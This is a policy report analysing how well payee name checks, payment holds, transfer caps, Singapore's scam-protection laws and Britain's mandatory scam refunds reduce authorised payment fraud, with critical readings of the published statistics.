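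In a redirected-invoice scam, a criminal with access to a supplier's mailbox sends a genuine-looking invoice with a money mule's account number. The clerk enters the supplier's name as it appeared on every earlier invoice, and the check returns "no match". The check handles this scam best, because the clerk already knows the name and probably has nobody on the phone explaining the mismatch away.

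In a "safe account" scam, a fake officer tells the victim that the bank has opened a protected account in her name. If she types her own name, the check returns "no match", which ought to end the scam. But the officer is still on the line and can say that protected accounts never show up in the system. Or he can tell her to type the name of the money mule who holds the account, claiming that this is the official in charge of it, and the check returns a match.

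Suppose a dishonest seller offers a laptop and gives the buyer the correct name on the account. The buyer types it and the check returns a match, but the laptop never arrives.

In a fake investment scam, the trading site tells the customer to pay a "settlement agent" and supplies the agent's name and account number. The name and account number also match. The customer would see a mismatch only if the scammer claimed that the account belonged to a well-known investment firm.

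| Payment | Where the payer got the name | Likely answer | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected invoice | Earlier dealings with the supplier | No match | Yes, if the payer stops |
| "Safe account" in the victim's name | The victim's own name | No match | Only if the victim rejects the excuse |
| "Safe account" in an "official's" name | The scammer | Match | No |
| Laptop that never arrives | The scammer | Match | No |
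| Fake investment through an "agent" | The scammer | Match | No |

In *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022), the Payment Systems Regulator divides British scams in a similar way. It expects the check to help with four of eight categories of authorised payment scam: impersonation of the police or a bank, other impersonation, redirected invoices, and emails from a fake chief executive. These four, which exclude purchase and investment scams, accounted for about half of the money lost to authorised scams in 2021.

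### British results for mistakes and for scams

Pay.UK, which runs the British service, reports a 59% fall in claims for payments to the wrong account since it launched in 2020. An earlier Pay.UK article, *Confirmation of Payee*, gave 53%. A claim is a request from the customer's bank for the other bank to return the money. Pay.UK counts the claims filed under "incorrect account" and divides them by the number of payments on Faster Payments, Britain's instant transfer network.

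The 59% drop is therefore in mistakes, such as a wrong digit or an outdated account number, not scams. It is a drop in the rate of mistakes, so it could partly reflect people making more payments and the same number of mistakes. To explain the whole drop, though, the number of payments would have had to rise to about 2.4 times its earlier level. The Payment Systems Regulator also found that the value of mistaken payments fell by 35% in the first full year of checks at the six largest banking groups. The evidence that name checks prevent mistakes is fairly good.

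For scams, the regulator looked at payments that customers of the six groups had sent in the four relevant categories. It compared how much went to banks that had introduced the check with how much went to banks that had not.

| Change since the third quarter of 2020 | Value of relevant scams | Number of relevant scams |
|---|---|---|
| To the third quarter of 2021 | −10% | −35% |
| To the fourth quarter of 2021 | −17% | −43% |
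| To the first quarter of 2022 | −16% | −21% |
| To the second quarter of 2022 | No discernible effect | No discernible effect |

The number of scams fell by more than their total value, so the check mostly stopped smaller ones. The largest fall in value, 17%, applies to only half of scam losses, so it amounts to less than 9% of the total. Within two years of the launch, the regulator could no longer detect any effect.

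The earlier figures may also exaggerate the benefit, because a scam that moves from one group of banks to the other counts twice. Suppose banks with the check receive £80 million of these scams and banks without it receive £20 million. If criminals shift £3 million from the first group to the second, scams fall by about 4% at the first and rise by 15% at the second. The banks with the check appear to have done 16% better than the others, although total losses are the same.

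Criminals did shift to banks without the check. Strategy& cites the regulator's earlier finding that, in the first quarter after the launch, relevant scams fell by more than 10% at banks with the check and rose by more than 60% at banks without it. If banks with the check had accounted for 80% of the losses beforehand, changes of exactly 10% and 60% would have left total losses 4% higher. By 2022, banks without the check handled less than 5% of Faster Payments by value but received 15% to 20% of the money from these scams.

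The Payment Systems Regulator responded by ordering about 400 more firms to join. It estimated that this would prevent £6.5 million to £19 million of scams a year and about £2 million of mistaken payments, at a cost of around £20 million a year. The estimate assumed that the check cuts relevant scams by 10% to 17%, leaving out the latest comparison, which had found no effect. But the regulator's earlier data could not reflect the effect of complete coverage, which removes the easiest way to avoid the check.

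According to Finextra, the check now covers almost 99% of transactions on Faster Payments and Chaps, the British network for large transfers. Authorised scams still cost more than £213 million in the first half of 2024, when most of that coverage was already in place, though losses might have been higher without it. Pay.UK also says losses from some kinds of fraud have fallen 20% to 40% since 2020, but comparing losses before and after the launch doesn't separate the check's effect from that of everything else banks did in those years.

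Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes an independent evaluation, published in July 2026, of mandatory refunds for victims and the publication of each firm's fraud figures. The evaluation did not cover the name check. Refunds became mandatory in October 2024, and the last group of firms had to offer name checks by the end of the same month. Some of the £73 million fall in fraud could therefore be due to the wider use of name checks, and nobody has separated their effect from that of refunds.

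### Where the Dutch figure comes from

Dutch banks started earlier. According to the Dutch Payments Association's *Payment fraud losses fall sharply again*, Rabobank developed the check for introduction in 2017, and the other banks were to follow. It was meant to prevent mistaken transfers and invoice fraud. Supporters of name checks often cite an 81% fall in Dutch fraud, but they disagree about which type of fraud fell.

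Vixio, a regulatory news service, traces the 81% figure to Antonius Manders, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, who told the European Commission in a parliamentary question that fraudulent domestic transfers had dropped by that much. Vixio doesn't report a source for his claim. Strategy& quotes the same question. Signicat, which sells SurePay's Dutch system, instead says the system cut "bank and identity fraud" by 81% and failures in signing up new customers by 90%. Fraudulent transfers and identity fraud are different, and a single system is unlikely to have reduced both by exactly the same percentage.

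A provider also told the British regulator that fraud and mistaken payments had both fallen by more than three quarters in an unnamed European country, which may be the same claim. None of these reports gives a starting year, a number of cases or a comparison with banks that had no check.

Manders also said Dutch banks were reporting a massive increase in fraudulent transfers to accounts elsewhere in Europe, where no check applied. One Dutch bank similarly told Strategy& that invoice fraud had fallen significantly within the country and fraudulent transfers had moved abroad. The check probably did reduce redirected invoices between Dutch accounts, but the 81% figure doesn't measure how much less money people lost. In 2025, about 10% of people in the Netherlands aged 15 or over were victims of online scams and fraud, according to official statistics cited by DNB, the Dutch central bank. Many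 were presumably victims of purchase scams, which a name check cannot catch.

### The first year in the EU and Australia

Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer the check free for ordinary and instant euro transfers. The scheme that connects them had 2,785 members by early November 2025, according to NoCash's *EPC’s Verification of Payee scheme* (2025). Banks in Bulgaria were due to start phasing it in on 1 December 2026, according to Сега's *Банките ще сверяват код и получател за всеки превод* (2026), and EU countries outside the euro follow in 2027. The check now works across the euro area, which closes much of the gap that Dutch criminals used. Transfers beyond the euro area remain a weak point. PYMNTS's *Europe’s Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026) reports that checks on them still depend on systems built country by country.

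Most of the early results describe how often people see the check, not how much fraud it stops. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* counts 57.4 million checks in the Latvian central bank's system between October 2025 and February 2026. In a survey, 68% of Latvians had noticed the check, and half of those, about a third of the population, said it had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. Far fewer people could have been close to paying a scammer, so most of these cases were probably typing errors or genuine payees whose name differed from the bank's records.

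Lithuania's central bank says the check helps reduce the risk of fraud (Diena.lt, *Lietuvos bankas*, 2026). German coverage is more doubtful and raises the problem of mismatches (e.g. IT Finanzmagazin, *Ein Jahr Empfängerüberprüfung beim Banking*, 2026).

Very few "no match" answers are likely to indicate fraud. *Verification of Payee*, by Cazenave and Hollette, reports that checks at the French bank Natixis in December and January returned 66% match, 13% close match, 19% no match and 2% no answer. Strategy& cites an estimate that about 0.0012% of credit transfers in the EU were fraudulent in late 2020. If both figures applied, a million transfers would produce 190,000 "no match" answers and 12 frauds. Even if every fraud produced a "no match", about one in 16,000 of those answers would be a fraud. One provider in Strategy&'s comparison found mismatches in only about 1% of checks, which would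 improve the odds to roughly one in 800.

Many mismatches on legitimate payments come from the banks' own paperwork. Cazenave and Hollette describe payers who copied the name from an official bank document and still did not get a match, because the document did not show the company's legal name. Joint accounts also cause mismatches. British customers see the check mainly when adding a new payee, but EU banks run it on transfers in general, so EU customers have more opportunities to learn to ignore a "no match" warning.

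Natixis saw little change in the number of transfers after name checks began, although almost a fifth of its checks ended in "no match", so most payers who got that result must have corrected the name or paid anyway. This was good news for banks that feared losing business, but it also suggests that few people treat a mismatch as a reason to stop.

Official fraud figures do not yet help much in judging whether the check works. French losses to scams that manipulate the customer rose by 37% to €245 million in the first half of 2025, before the check began (Banque de France, 2026). The bank's annual press release of September 2026, *À l'occasion de son dixième anniversaire, l'Observatoire salue la maîtrise globale*, still called for action against these scams, but it covers 2025, when the check operated for less than three months. The ECB's latest Europe-wide total, €4.2 billion of payment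 fraud, is for 2024.

Australia's banks began introducing the check in July 2025 and aimed to cover the whole country by December. Payment redirection, the kind of fraud the check should handle best, cost Australian businesses A$166.8 million in 2025, up 9.3% from 2024. Eftsure's *A name check at payment is the floor, not the finish line* takes these numbers from the national anti-scam centre. Eftsure sells payment checks to businesses, so it benefits from the conclusion that the banks' version is not enough. The rise is also weak evidence about whether the check works, because the banks only began introducing it halfway through the year. Losses in 2026 will be a fairer test of its effect.

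### How scammers get past it

The simplest way for a scammer to get around the check is to give the victim an excuse for the mismatch. Because so many legitimate payments fail the check, the scammer can truthfully say that it often gets names wrong. He might add that the account is new, that the company trades under another name, or that the payment goes through a parent company. Strategy& reports that more than a quarter of the relevant scam attempts in Britain still succeeded after a "no match". Like other coaching, an excuse works best when the scammer gives it in advance.

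A better way to evade the check is to avoid a mismatch. Chrystel-Anne Pomel, an anti-fraud coordinator writing with Cazenave and Hollette, says criminals tell companies that the check works better for individuals and suggest naming the supplier's finance director as the payee. The clerk then types the person's name and account number the criminal supplied and gets a match, which may reassure a clerk who would otherwise have phoned the supplier.

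Criminals can also choose an account whose name suits the story. A gang with 200 mule accounts can pick one with a foreign surname for a fake overseas landlord, or one in a woman's name for a romance scam. Language models make this easier because they can rewrite the emails, invoices and website to fit whatever name is available. A criminal can also register a company with almost the same name as a supplier and open an account for it. The payer then gets a close match with a name that looks right, and anyone who changes the spelling to the one shown gets a full match on the next attempt.

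Some payment systems have made this even easier by letting account holders choose the name that payers see. Singapore's PayNow, which sends money to a phone number, displays the recipient's name before the customer confirms. Users could replace their name with a nickname, so a mule could pick one that fitted the scam. Singapore withdrew the nicknames in June 2026 for that reason. PayNow users may still approve a name without thinking, because they only have to glance at it, whereas European customers have to type one first.

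Companies create a similar difficulty for European banks, because many trade under a name that isn't their legal one. Accepting trading names reduces false mismatches, but if a bank records them without proof, a business can use any name it likes. Cazenave and Hollette would rather compare a VAT or company registration number, which leaves less room for interpretation. The number helps only if the payer gets it from an earlier contract or an official register instead of the suspicious invoice.

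### Fake identities at account opening

A name check confirms whatever name the receiving bank accepted when it opened the account. If the bank accepted a forged passport, the name on that passport will show as a match.

Many banks now open accounts without meeting the customer. The applicant photographs an identity document and films their own face, and software compares the two and looks for signs of a live person. Generative AI can help a criminal fake both by producing an image of a document and animating a face to match it. In February 2024, Hong Kong police described a group that had used eight stolen identity cards to apply for 90 loans and register 54 bank accounts between July and September 2023. At least 20 times, the group used deepfakes of the people on the cards to trick facial recognition.

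In November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, warned that American banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, particularly fake identity documents used to get past checks on new customers. One warning sign it listed was an applicant using a webcam plug-in during a live check, which can show the bank a prepared video instead of the camera's picture.

Neither source shows what share of mule accounts depends on AI. Banks can report only the fakes they suspect, and a mule who lends or sells a genuine account needs no forgery. But forgery lets a criminal choose the name on the account, which recruiting a mule does not. A criminal who can open an account in the name of a supplier's director or a victim's grandson can pass the name check even when the payer knows who should receive the money.

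Because forgeries are cheap, a criminal can also apply to many banks. If each bank's checks stop 95% of fake applicants, a criminal who applies to 50 banks has a 92% chance of opening at least one account, assuming the banks decide independently. Banks can make this harder by sharing details of rejected applications, and by reading the chip in a passport instead of using a photograph of it. The issuing country digitally signs the data on the chip, and an AI-generated image can't reproduce that signature. Reading the chip doesn't stop a willing mule, or a thief who has a genuine passport and a deepfake of its owner. How much a bank spends on these checks depends partly on whether it has to cover the money that victims send to its mule accounts.

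### What to choose

Every bank should offer the check, since it prevents mistakes and makes it harder to redirect invoice payments. Banks should first reduce mismatches on legitimate accounts by correcting their own records and adding trading names they have verified. For a large payment to a new account, the bank should treat "no match" as a reason for concern, alongside the amount and the customer's habits, as well as telling the customer. A bank should never tell customers that a match means the payment is safe.

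A company should check the account names of all its suppliers before invoices fall due, if its bank or software allows this. If a name doesn't match, the company should call the supplier on the number already on file. It should also make that call for any new account, even if the name matches. Bulk payments need particular care because in the EU the check is optional for business customers who send them, and Cazenave and Hollette found that most of their corporate clients were still assessing it.

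Households need to follow two rules, which are to type the name of the person or business they mean to pay, never a name that a caller has given them, and never to change the name just to get a match. Neither rule helps with a dishonest seller or a fake investment, where the payer does not independently know whose account it should be.

The check is failing if many confirmed victims saw "no match" and continued, which calls for a clearer warning or a stronger intervention by the bank. If most of them saw "match", scammers are giving victims the name on the account, and a better warning won't help. Banks should record the result of the check for every scam payment to tell these cases apart. Other bad signs are fraud that moves to countries without the check, and a bank that cites a drop in mistaken payments as proof that it has reduced scams.

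## Holding, delaying and capping payments

With a name check, the payer can see a mismatch and still send the money. With a payment hold, the bank delays the payment for a set time, however sure the customer is. Banks usually decide which payments to hold from facts in their own records, such as the size of the payment or how new the payee is. A hold, like a name check, therefore doesn't require anyone to recognise a fake.

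The price is that banks also delay honest customers. And a delay helps a victim only if something changes their mind before it ends.

### Five ways to slow or block a payment

Banks and governments use several designs, and Singapore has all of them.

| Measure | What triggers it in Singapore | Who can end it early |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on a payment | More than half of a large balance leaves within a day, or the bank suspects fraud | The customer, after verifying the payment with the bank |
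| Fixed wait | The customer adds a payee, raises a limit or changes contact details | Nobody, as DBS describes its rule |
| Cap | A transfer exceeds the daily limit | The customer, by raising the limit |
| Lock on savings | The customer switches it on | The customer, usually in person |
| Restriction order | Police have reason to believe the customer will pay a scammer | The police, including on appeal |

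Banks apply caps, fixed waits and locks to everybody, without judging whether a payment is fraudulent. These measures therefore still apply when a bank fails to recognise a scam, but a criminal can learn the rules and plan around them.

The cap is the oldest of Singapore's current measures. In 2022 the country's banks agreed to set the default limit for online transfers at S$5,000 or lower, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore (2022). This limits what a panicking victim can lose in one afternoon, but a patient scammer can take more over several days. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, says romance-scam victims make 9.7 payments on average before they realise the scam. At S$5,000 each, those payments would total S$48,500 without exceeding the cap.

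Fintech News Singapore reports that since 7 March 2026 DBS, one of Singapore's largest banks, has made customers wait 12 hours before a new payee, a higher limit or a change of contact details takes effect. During the wait, the bank sends alerts to the customer's registered contact details. This protects customers very well if a criminal gets into their account, because they see the alert and can report it. But the alert won't seem odd to a customer who added the payee on a fake officer's instructions.

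The savings lock, Money Lock, puts part of a customer's balance out of reach of digital transfers. By June 2026 about 589,000 customers had locked up close to S$49 billion, an average of about S$83,000 each, according to the Singapore Police Force. It too works best against a criminal who has broken into the account. But it also adds a step when a scammer is coaching the victim, because the scammer must first persuade them to unlock the money, which usually requires a trip that staff might notice.

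In February 2026, the Central Provident Fund, Singapore's compulsory retirement savings scheme, began letting members name up to two trusted people who receive copies of notifications about important transactions. These people can't see the account or block anything, but they can find out about a transaction that a scammer has told the victim to keep secret.

### Singapore's 24-hour hold

The strictest automatic rule began at seven major retail banks in Singapore on 15 October 2025 (Association of Banks in Singapore, *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025*, 2025). It covers personal current and savings accounts holding at least S$50,000. If a digital transfer would bring the total leaving an account within 24 hours to more than half of its balance, the bank holds the transfer for 24 hours or rejects it. The bank does the same with every later transfer from the account.

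The bank tells the customer at once in its app or on its website, and the customer can cancel the payment. If the customer does nothing, the bank releases the payment after 24 hours. Customers who need it to go through sooner can verify it with the bank at a branch, at a cash machine or by phone, depending on the bank. Standing instructions, regular direct debits and bills from recognised billing organisations are exempt.

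OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework* page explains that customers can't opt out. They also can't approve a payee in advance. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) say that even a transfer to the customer's own account at another bank may be held, because the sending bank can't see who owns it. According to Mondo Visione, one customer complained about this in the press within days of the announcement, and the banks and the regulator replied that they would keep refining the measure. Exempting such transfers would be risky because they can be the first step in a scam. Scammers in Singapore now have victims open a cryptocurrency account in their own name and fund it from the bank.

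These waits can add up to 36 hours. Suppose a DBS customer with S$100,000 and the default limit wants to send S$60,000 to someone new. Adding the payee and raising the limit take 12 hours if the customer does both together, and the transfer is then delayed for another 24. That gives the customer time to sleep and perhaps talk to somebody.

A scammer who has read the published terms can avoid a hold. From the same S$100,000 account, a transfer of S$50,000 goes through because it is exactly half the balance. A day later, S$25,000 goes through for the same reason. The remaining S$25,000 is below the threshold, so the rule no longer applies, and the account is empty in little more than two days. The banks' other fraud checks may catch this, and some banks vary the details, but any public threshold has this weakness. The rule also applies to each account separately, so a customer can empty three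 accounts of S$49,000 each without triggering it.

Long scams can stay under the threshold even when the scammer doesn't plan it. Sun Xueling, then a junior home affairs minister, told parliament about a 64-year-old woman who lost about S$400,000 to a man supposedly working on an oil rig. She paid him over about two years, an average of S$17,000 a month, and many of the payments were probably too small a share of her balance to reach the threshold.

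### Victims who still believe after a day

The association calls the 24-hour hold a cognitive break. That makes sense for fake-official scams, which depend on panic. A day makes very little difference in a scam built on months of trust, and the scammer can prepare the victim for the hold just as he can for a warning screen.

Some victims persist despite much stronger intervention than a delay. Sun (2025), in *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, said the oil-rig victim kept paying while police and relatives tried to convince her it was a scam. Banks and the police also approached a 33-year-old man who had put S$200,000 into a fake investment, but he didn't believe them and tried to borrow more from his parents. Until 2025, neither the banks nor the police had any legal power to stop such people.

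Since 1 July 2025, the Protection from Scams Act has let police officers order banks to suspend a person's transfers, cash machine access and credit if there is reason to believe the person will pay a scammer and the order is necessary to protect them. The order is meant as a last resort, so the police may not issue one if, for instance, the victim agrees to let a trusted sibling watch the account. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times, to 180 days in all. The person can draw money for living expenses and appeal to the Commissioner of Police.

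After 180 days the order lapses even if the victim is still determined to pay. Sun said in closing the debate that responsibility must then lie with the individual. The time limit is a compromise between the views of the roughly 90% of public consultation respondents who supported the law and the minority who objected that it intrudes on people's right to use their own money.

Sun expected five to ten orders a month. The police issued 18 in the first full year, to 30 June 2026, or one and a half a month. Perhaps officers now persuade more people because they can mention the order, or they find fewer victims who resist persuasion than they expected. The count doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't show how many of the 18 had stopped believing the scammer when their order ended, which would be the best measure of whether the law works. The orders don't cover e-wallets, remittance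 firms or cryptocurrency exchanges, and they don't stop a relative from sending the money on the victim's behalf.

Another law, passed in September 2026, targets the accounts that receive the money. Police can have an account disabled for up to 30 days, renewable once, on suspicion that someone will use it for a scam (Goh, 2026, *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*). They can also restrict a suspected mule's access to services for up to three years. Mistakes are more likely because police need only suspicion, and members of parliament worried about innocent people losing access to their accounts, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026).

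### Singapore's losses, counted twice

Singapore's scam losses rose from S$651.8 million in 2023 to S$1,112.4 million in 2024, then fell 17.9% to S$913.1 million in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. A few very large cases drive these totals. Four cases accounted for S$237.9 million of the 2024 losses, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025), which is more than the entire S$199.3 million fall in 2025. The number of cases also dropped by 27.6%, so the improvement wasn't due only to the absence of those four cases, but total losses are an unreliable measure of it.

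For the first half of 2026 the police again report a fall in losses, from S$500.2 million a year earlier to S$410.6 million (17.9%). This figure is misleading because it compares a first count with a revised one. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025) originally put losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456.4 million, and that total has since been revised up by almost 10%. The fall between the two first counts was 10%.

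| Losses, first half of the year | 2025, first count | 2025, revised | 2026, first count | Official change | First count to first count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scams | S$456.4m | S$500.2m | S$410.6m | −17.9% | −10.0% |
| Investment | S$145.4m | S$178.9m | S$169.8m | −5.1% | +16.8% |
| Fake officials | S$126.5m | S$132.9m | S$90.8m | −31.7% | −28.2% |
| Jobs | S$59.0m | S$64.0m | S$34.9m | −45.5% | −40.8% |
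| Phishing | S$30.4m | S$30.0m | S$9.6m | −68.0% | −68.4% |

A year earlier, the police had likewise announced a 12.6% fall in losses for the first half of 2025, which later shrank to 4.3%. The 2024 figure had been revised from S$385.6 million to S$522.4 million because cases were reclassified, according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025). The first published figure for the first half of 2025 was 18% higher than the first published figure for the same period in 2024.

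Investment scams have the largest revision in the table, 23%. Late reports may be part of the reason, since victims can take months to discover the scam. It is better to wait for the revised 2026 figure before judging whether investment losses are falling.

The pattern across scam types is roughly what we would expect if waits worked. Losses fell steeply for phishing, where the real customer can cancel, and for fake officials, where panic may fade overnight. Losses from investment scams, which rest on trust, barely fell or rose. But other measures explain the pattern equally well. Cases that began with a phone call halved, from 3,206 to 1,631, and a hold on payments can't prevent scam calls. Banks had also stopped using texted codes to approve many card purchases. Losses from business email compromise almost tripled to S$57.3 million, and the 24-hour rule covers only personal accounts.

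### Britain's power to delay, and waits elsewhere

Britain relies on suspicion about a particular payment instead of a fixed threshold. Since 30 October 2024, a bank has been able to delay an outgoing payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), the bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day, need the time to contact the customer or a third party, and delay the payment no longer than necessary. The delay can add up to 72 hours, for a maximum of four business days in all, according to the FCA, the British financial regulator. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and how to unblock the payment, according to the UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*.

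This design spares most honest customers a delay, but it works only if the bank suspects a scam. A customer whom the scammer has coached well gives the bank little reason for suspicion.

It is unclear how often banks use the power. In a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Payments*, the Treasury said that each firm decides whether to use it and that the Treasury does not collect data on its use. Before the rules took effect, the FCA had set out three measures for judging them: how many delayed payments customers went on to complete, how many turned out to be fraudulent, and how long the delays lasted. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether a four-day delay works better than a one-day delay.

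South Korea delays the recipient instead. When a larger transfer arrives, the account holder can't withdraw the money at a cash machine for 30 minutes, which gives the victim some time to raise the alarm before a mule can take the cash. The sender doesn't notice the delay. But scams can last much longer than half an hour. Charlotte Cowles, the New York columnist, was on the phone to her scammers for five hours. From December 2016, China delayed cash-machine transfers to other people's accounts by 24 hours and let the sender cancel in the meantime. Singapore's banks now do much the same for large online transfers.

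### Staff who ask questions

None of these digital holds applies to a customer withdrawing cash at a branch, where only counter staff can cause a delay. Singapore's rule expressly excludes withdrawals at branches and cash machines.

Training bank staff seems to help. In a six-month American trial of AARP's BankSafe course, which Virginia Tech evaluated in 2019, trained staff saved customers about 16 times as much money as untrained staff did. That ratio probably overstates the benefit. The total saved was only about $900,000, so a few large cases could shift the ratio a lot, and staff who have just learned to spot exploitation will also record more of it. A customer stopped at one bank may also send the money through another the next day.

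Customers like the Boston teacher are hard to protect because a scammer has told them to lie when staff ask about a withdrawal. Rather than repeat the question, staff do better to take the customer to a separate room, ask them to switch off their phone in case the scammer is listening, and offer to call a relative or the police together. In Britain, staff can call the police to the branch under the Banking Protocol. In Singapore, a teller who fails to persuade the customer can make a report, which can start the process that leads to a restriction order.

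### Cash, gold and cryptocurrency

Criminals respond to slower transfers by avoiding them. At least 131 victims in Singapore handed over gold bars in 2025, according to The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026), and the police link the shift to stricter bank checks and better detection of mule accounts. In under three weeks of February 2026, victims made 18 reports of handing gold, jewellery or watches to fake officials, according to a police advisory covered in The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lose S$2.9mil in less than three weeks* (2026). They lost at least S$2.9 million, an average of about S$161,000 per report, which is more than twice the average for fake-official scams.

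This displacement seems too small to cancel what the banks achieve. If all 131 gold cases had cost S$161,000 each, they would total about S$21 million, a little over 2% of losses in 2025. Cash handovers would add to that, but physical handovers have not simply replaced bank transfers. The switch is still disastrous for an individual victim, because gold can't be recalled once it is handed over.

The police already described handovers of cash and gold as rising in August 2025, when only DBS had a 24-hour hold, so the hold didn't start the trend. They also described a trick in which victims pay money onto their own credit cards, apparently to raise the spending limit before buying gold. To the bank, this may look like an ordinary bill payment.

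Cryptocurrency has moved the other way. Chua (2025) reported in *Scam victims in Singapore lose record $1.1 billion in 2024* that its share of losses rose from 6.8% in 2023 to almost 25% in 2024. The share then fell to 20% in 2025 and 16% in the first half of 2026. These figures leave out bank transfers to fake cryptocurrency platforms and are prone to revision. The total for the first half of 2025 was revised from S$81.6 million to S$114.9 million. The official fall of 43% is measured from the revised total, and comparing first counts gives a fall of about 20%.

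### What a hold costs and saves

Gan Kim Yong, who chairs Singapore's central bank, has acknowledged the burden on honest customers. He said in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (Gan, 2026) that a substantial number of flagged transactions turn out to be legitimate. He gave no figure, so the example below uses invented numbers, which a bank can replace with its own.

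Suppose a bank holds 10,000 payments a month for 24 hours. One in 50 is a scam, and the average scam payment is S$20,000. Three in ten victims cancel during the hold, and a quarter of those later pay the scammer some other way. One in 20 honest customers loses S$100, for example to a late fee, and one in five phones the bank, at S$10 a call.

| | Starting case | Scams rarer (1 in 1,000) | Victims more convinced (3% cancel) |
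|---|---|---|---|
| Scams among the held payments | 200 | 10 | 200 |
| Scams stopped for good | 45 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| Money saved | S$900,000 | S$45,000 | S$90,000 |
| Honest payments delayed | 9,800 | 9,990 | 9,800 |
| Cost of those delays | S$68,600 | S$69,900 | S$68,600 |
| Honest payments delayed per scam stopped | 218 | 4,440 | 2,178 |

In the starting case the hold is clearly worthwhile, even though 98% of the people it delays are making legitimate payments. It breaks even when about one held payment in 640 is a scam. If scams are rarer than that, the bank is better off narrowing the criteria for a hold than making the hold longer.

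The last column matters just as much, because a hold barely pays for itself if hardly anyone changes their mind, however well the bank picks the payments. Calling every held customer during the 24 hours would cost the bank S$100,000 at S$10 a call, but it would save another S$300,000 if it raised the share of victims who cancel from 30% to 40%. Customers must be able to check that the call is genuine, or scammers will start making such calls too.

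### What to choose

A bank should have both a public and a private rule for detecting when an account is being drained rapidly. The public rule tells customers what to expect, and the private one, based on the customer's habits, catches cases where a scammer has coached the customer to stay just under the public threshold. The bank should count all of a customer's accounts together and include large cash withdrawals in the total. It should release the biggest sums only after someone has spoken to the customer, preferably with a relative present if the customer agrees, and not automatically after a day.

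Households can set their daily transfer limit to what they spend, lock savings they don't expect to need, and name a relative to receive alerts where the bank or pension fund allows it. These steps work best if taken before a scammer calls, because once the scam is under way the victim will see the lock as an obstacle. Companies can't rely on rules written for personal accounts, but they can impose their own one-day wait on the first payment to any new or changed supplier account. This costs almost nothing if invoices aren't already late.

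A hold is failing if many held payments go through and customers later report them as scams. In that case, the bank is already holding the right customers' payments but needs to use the waiting time better. Clusters of transfers at just under half the balance mean that criminals have learned the rule. If customers cancel a held payment and withdraw cash the same week, the scam is still going on. To find out whether 24 hours is the right length, a bank can vary the hold at random between customers and compare how many victims cancel. This would be more informative than another year of national totals.

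## Making banks and platforms bear the loss

Holding payments and phoning customers costs a bank money. If victims bear their own losses, the bank pays for these checks while others get most of the benefit, so it has little reason to do more of them. A bank that must refund victims saves money with every scam it stops. A bank can also guard against scams more easily than a customer can, because it can build a control once and apply it to every payment, while a customer has to judge every call correctly for years.

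The argument is at least as strong for the receiving bank, which holds the money mule's account. Yet until October 2024, a British receiving bank generally owed the victim nothing.

### The British refund rule

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund customers whom a scammer deceived into making a transfer. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a review that the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, sets out the terms:

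- The customer's bank refunds up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days, and the receiving bank bears half of the cost.
- The bank may keep back up to £100 of each claim, called the excess.
- The bank may refuse if the customer was grossly careless, for example by ignoring a clear warning or failing to report the scam promptly.
- The bank can't use the excess or the carelessness exception against someone whose vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves.

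Someone who loses £5,000 may therefore get £4,900 back, with each bank paying £2,450. The excess matters most for small losses. In the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), a third of recent victims had lost less than £50, and a bank that applies the full excess owes them nothing. The rule protects individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff, so it would not cover a company the size of Arup.

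The rule replaced a voluntary code from 2019. In 2023 the code's members refunded 68% of the money their customers lost, while other firms, excluding TSB, refunded 17%.

Splitting refunds equally between the sending and receiving banks can weaken the sending bank's reason to prevent scams. Suppose a new warning system would cost the sending bank £1 million a year and prevent £1.5 million of refunds. The sending bank would save only £750,000, and receiving banks would save the rest. The sending bank would therefore lose money on a system that benefits the banks as a group. Under the old code, it usually paid the whole refund, so it would have gained. But the split also gives receiving banks a reason to find and close mule accounts.

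### What changed after the rule began

Frontier Economics collected data from 23 firms that handle 95% of transfers on Faster Payments. It compared April to December 2023 with the 12 months from October 2024, and treated the months between as a transition while firms prepared. It dated each scam by the day of the payment and counted only scams that victims reported within six months, so that recent scams didn't look rarer just because victims had had less time to report them.

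After allowing for a peak every summer, losses were about £6.1 million a month (21%) lower than in 2023, or £73 million a year. With other plausible dates for the transition, the fall was £5.5 million to £7.0 million a month. Firms refunded 65% of losses, up from 54%.

Because the rule reached every firm at once, Frontier Economics had no control group, so it looked at whether fraud fell most where the rule cost firms most. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their size, cut it by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%, and some didn't cut it at all. The pattern was similar for sending firms.

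That fits the theory, but the pattern could also appear without the rule. Firms that have an unusually bad nine months tend to improve afterwards, and firms with weak controls can improve most easily. The last extension of name checks and the new power to delay suspicious payments also came in October 2024.

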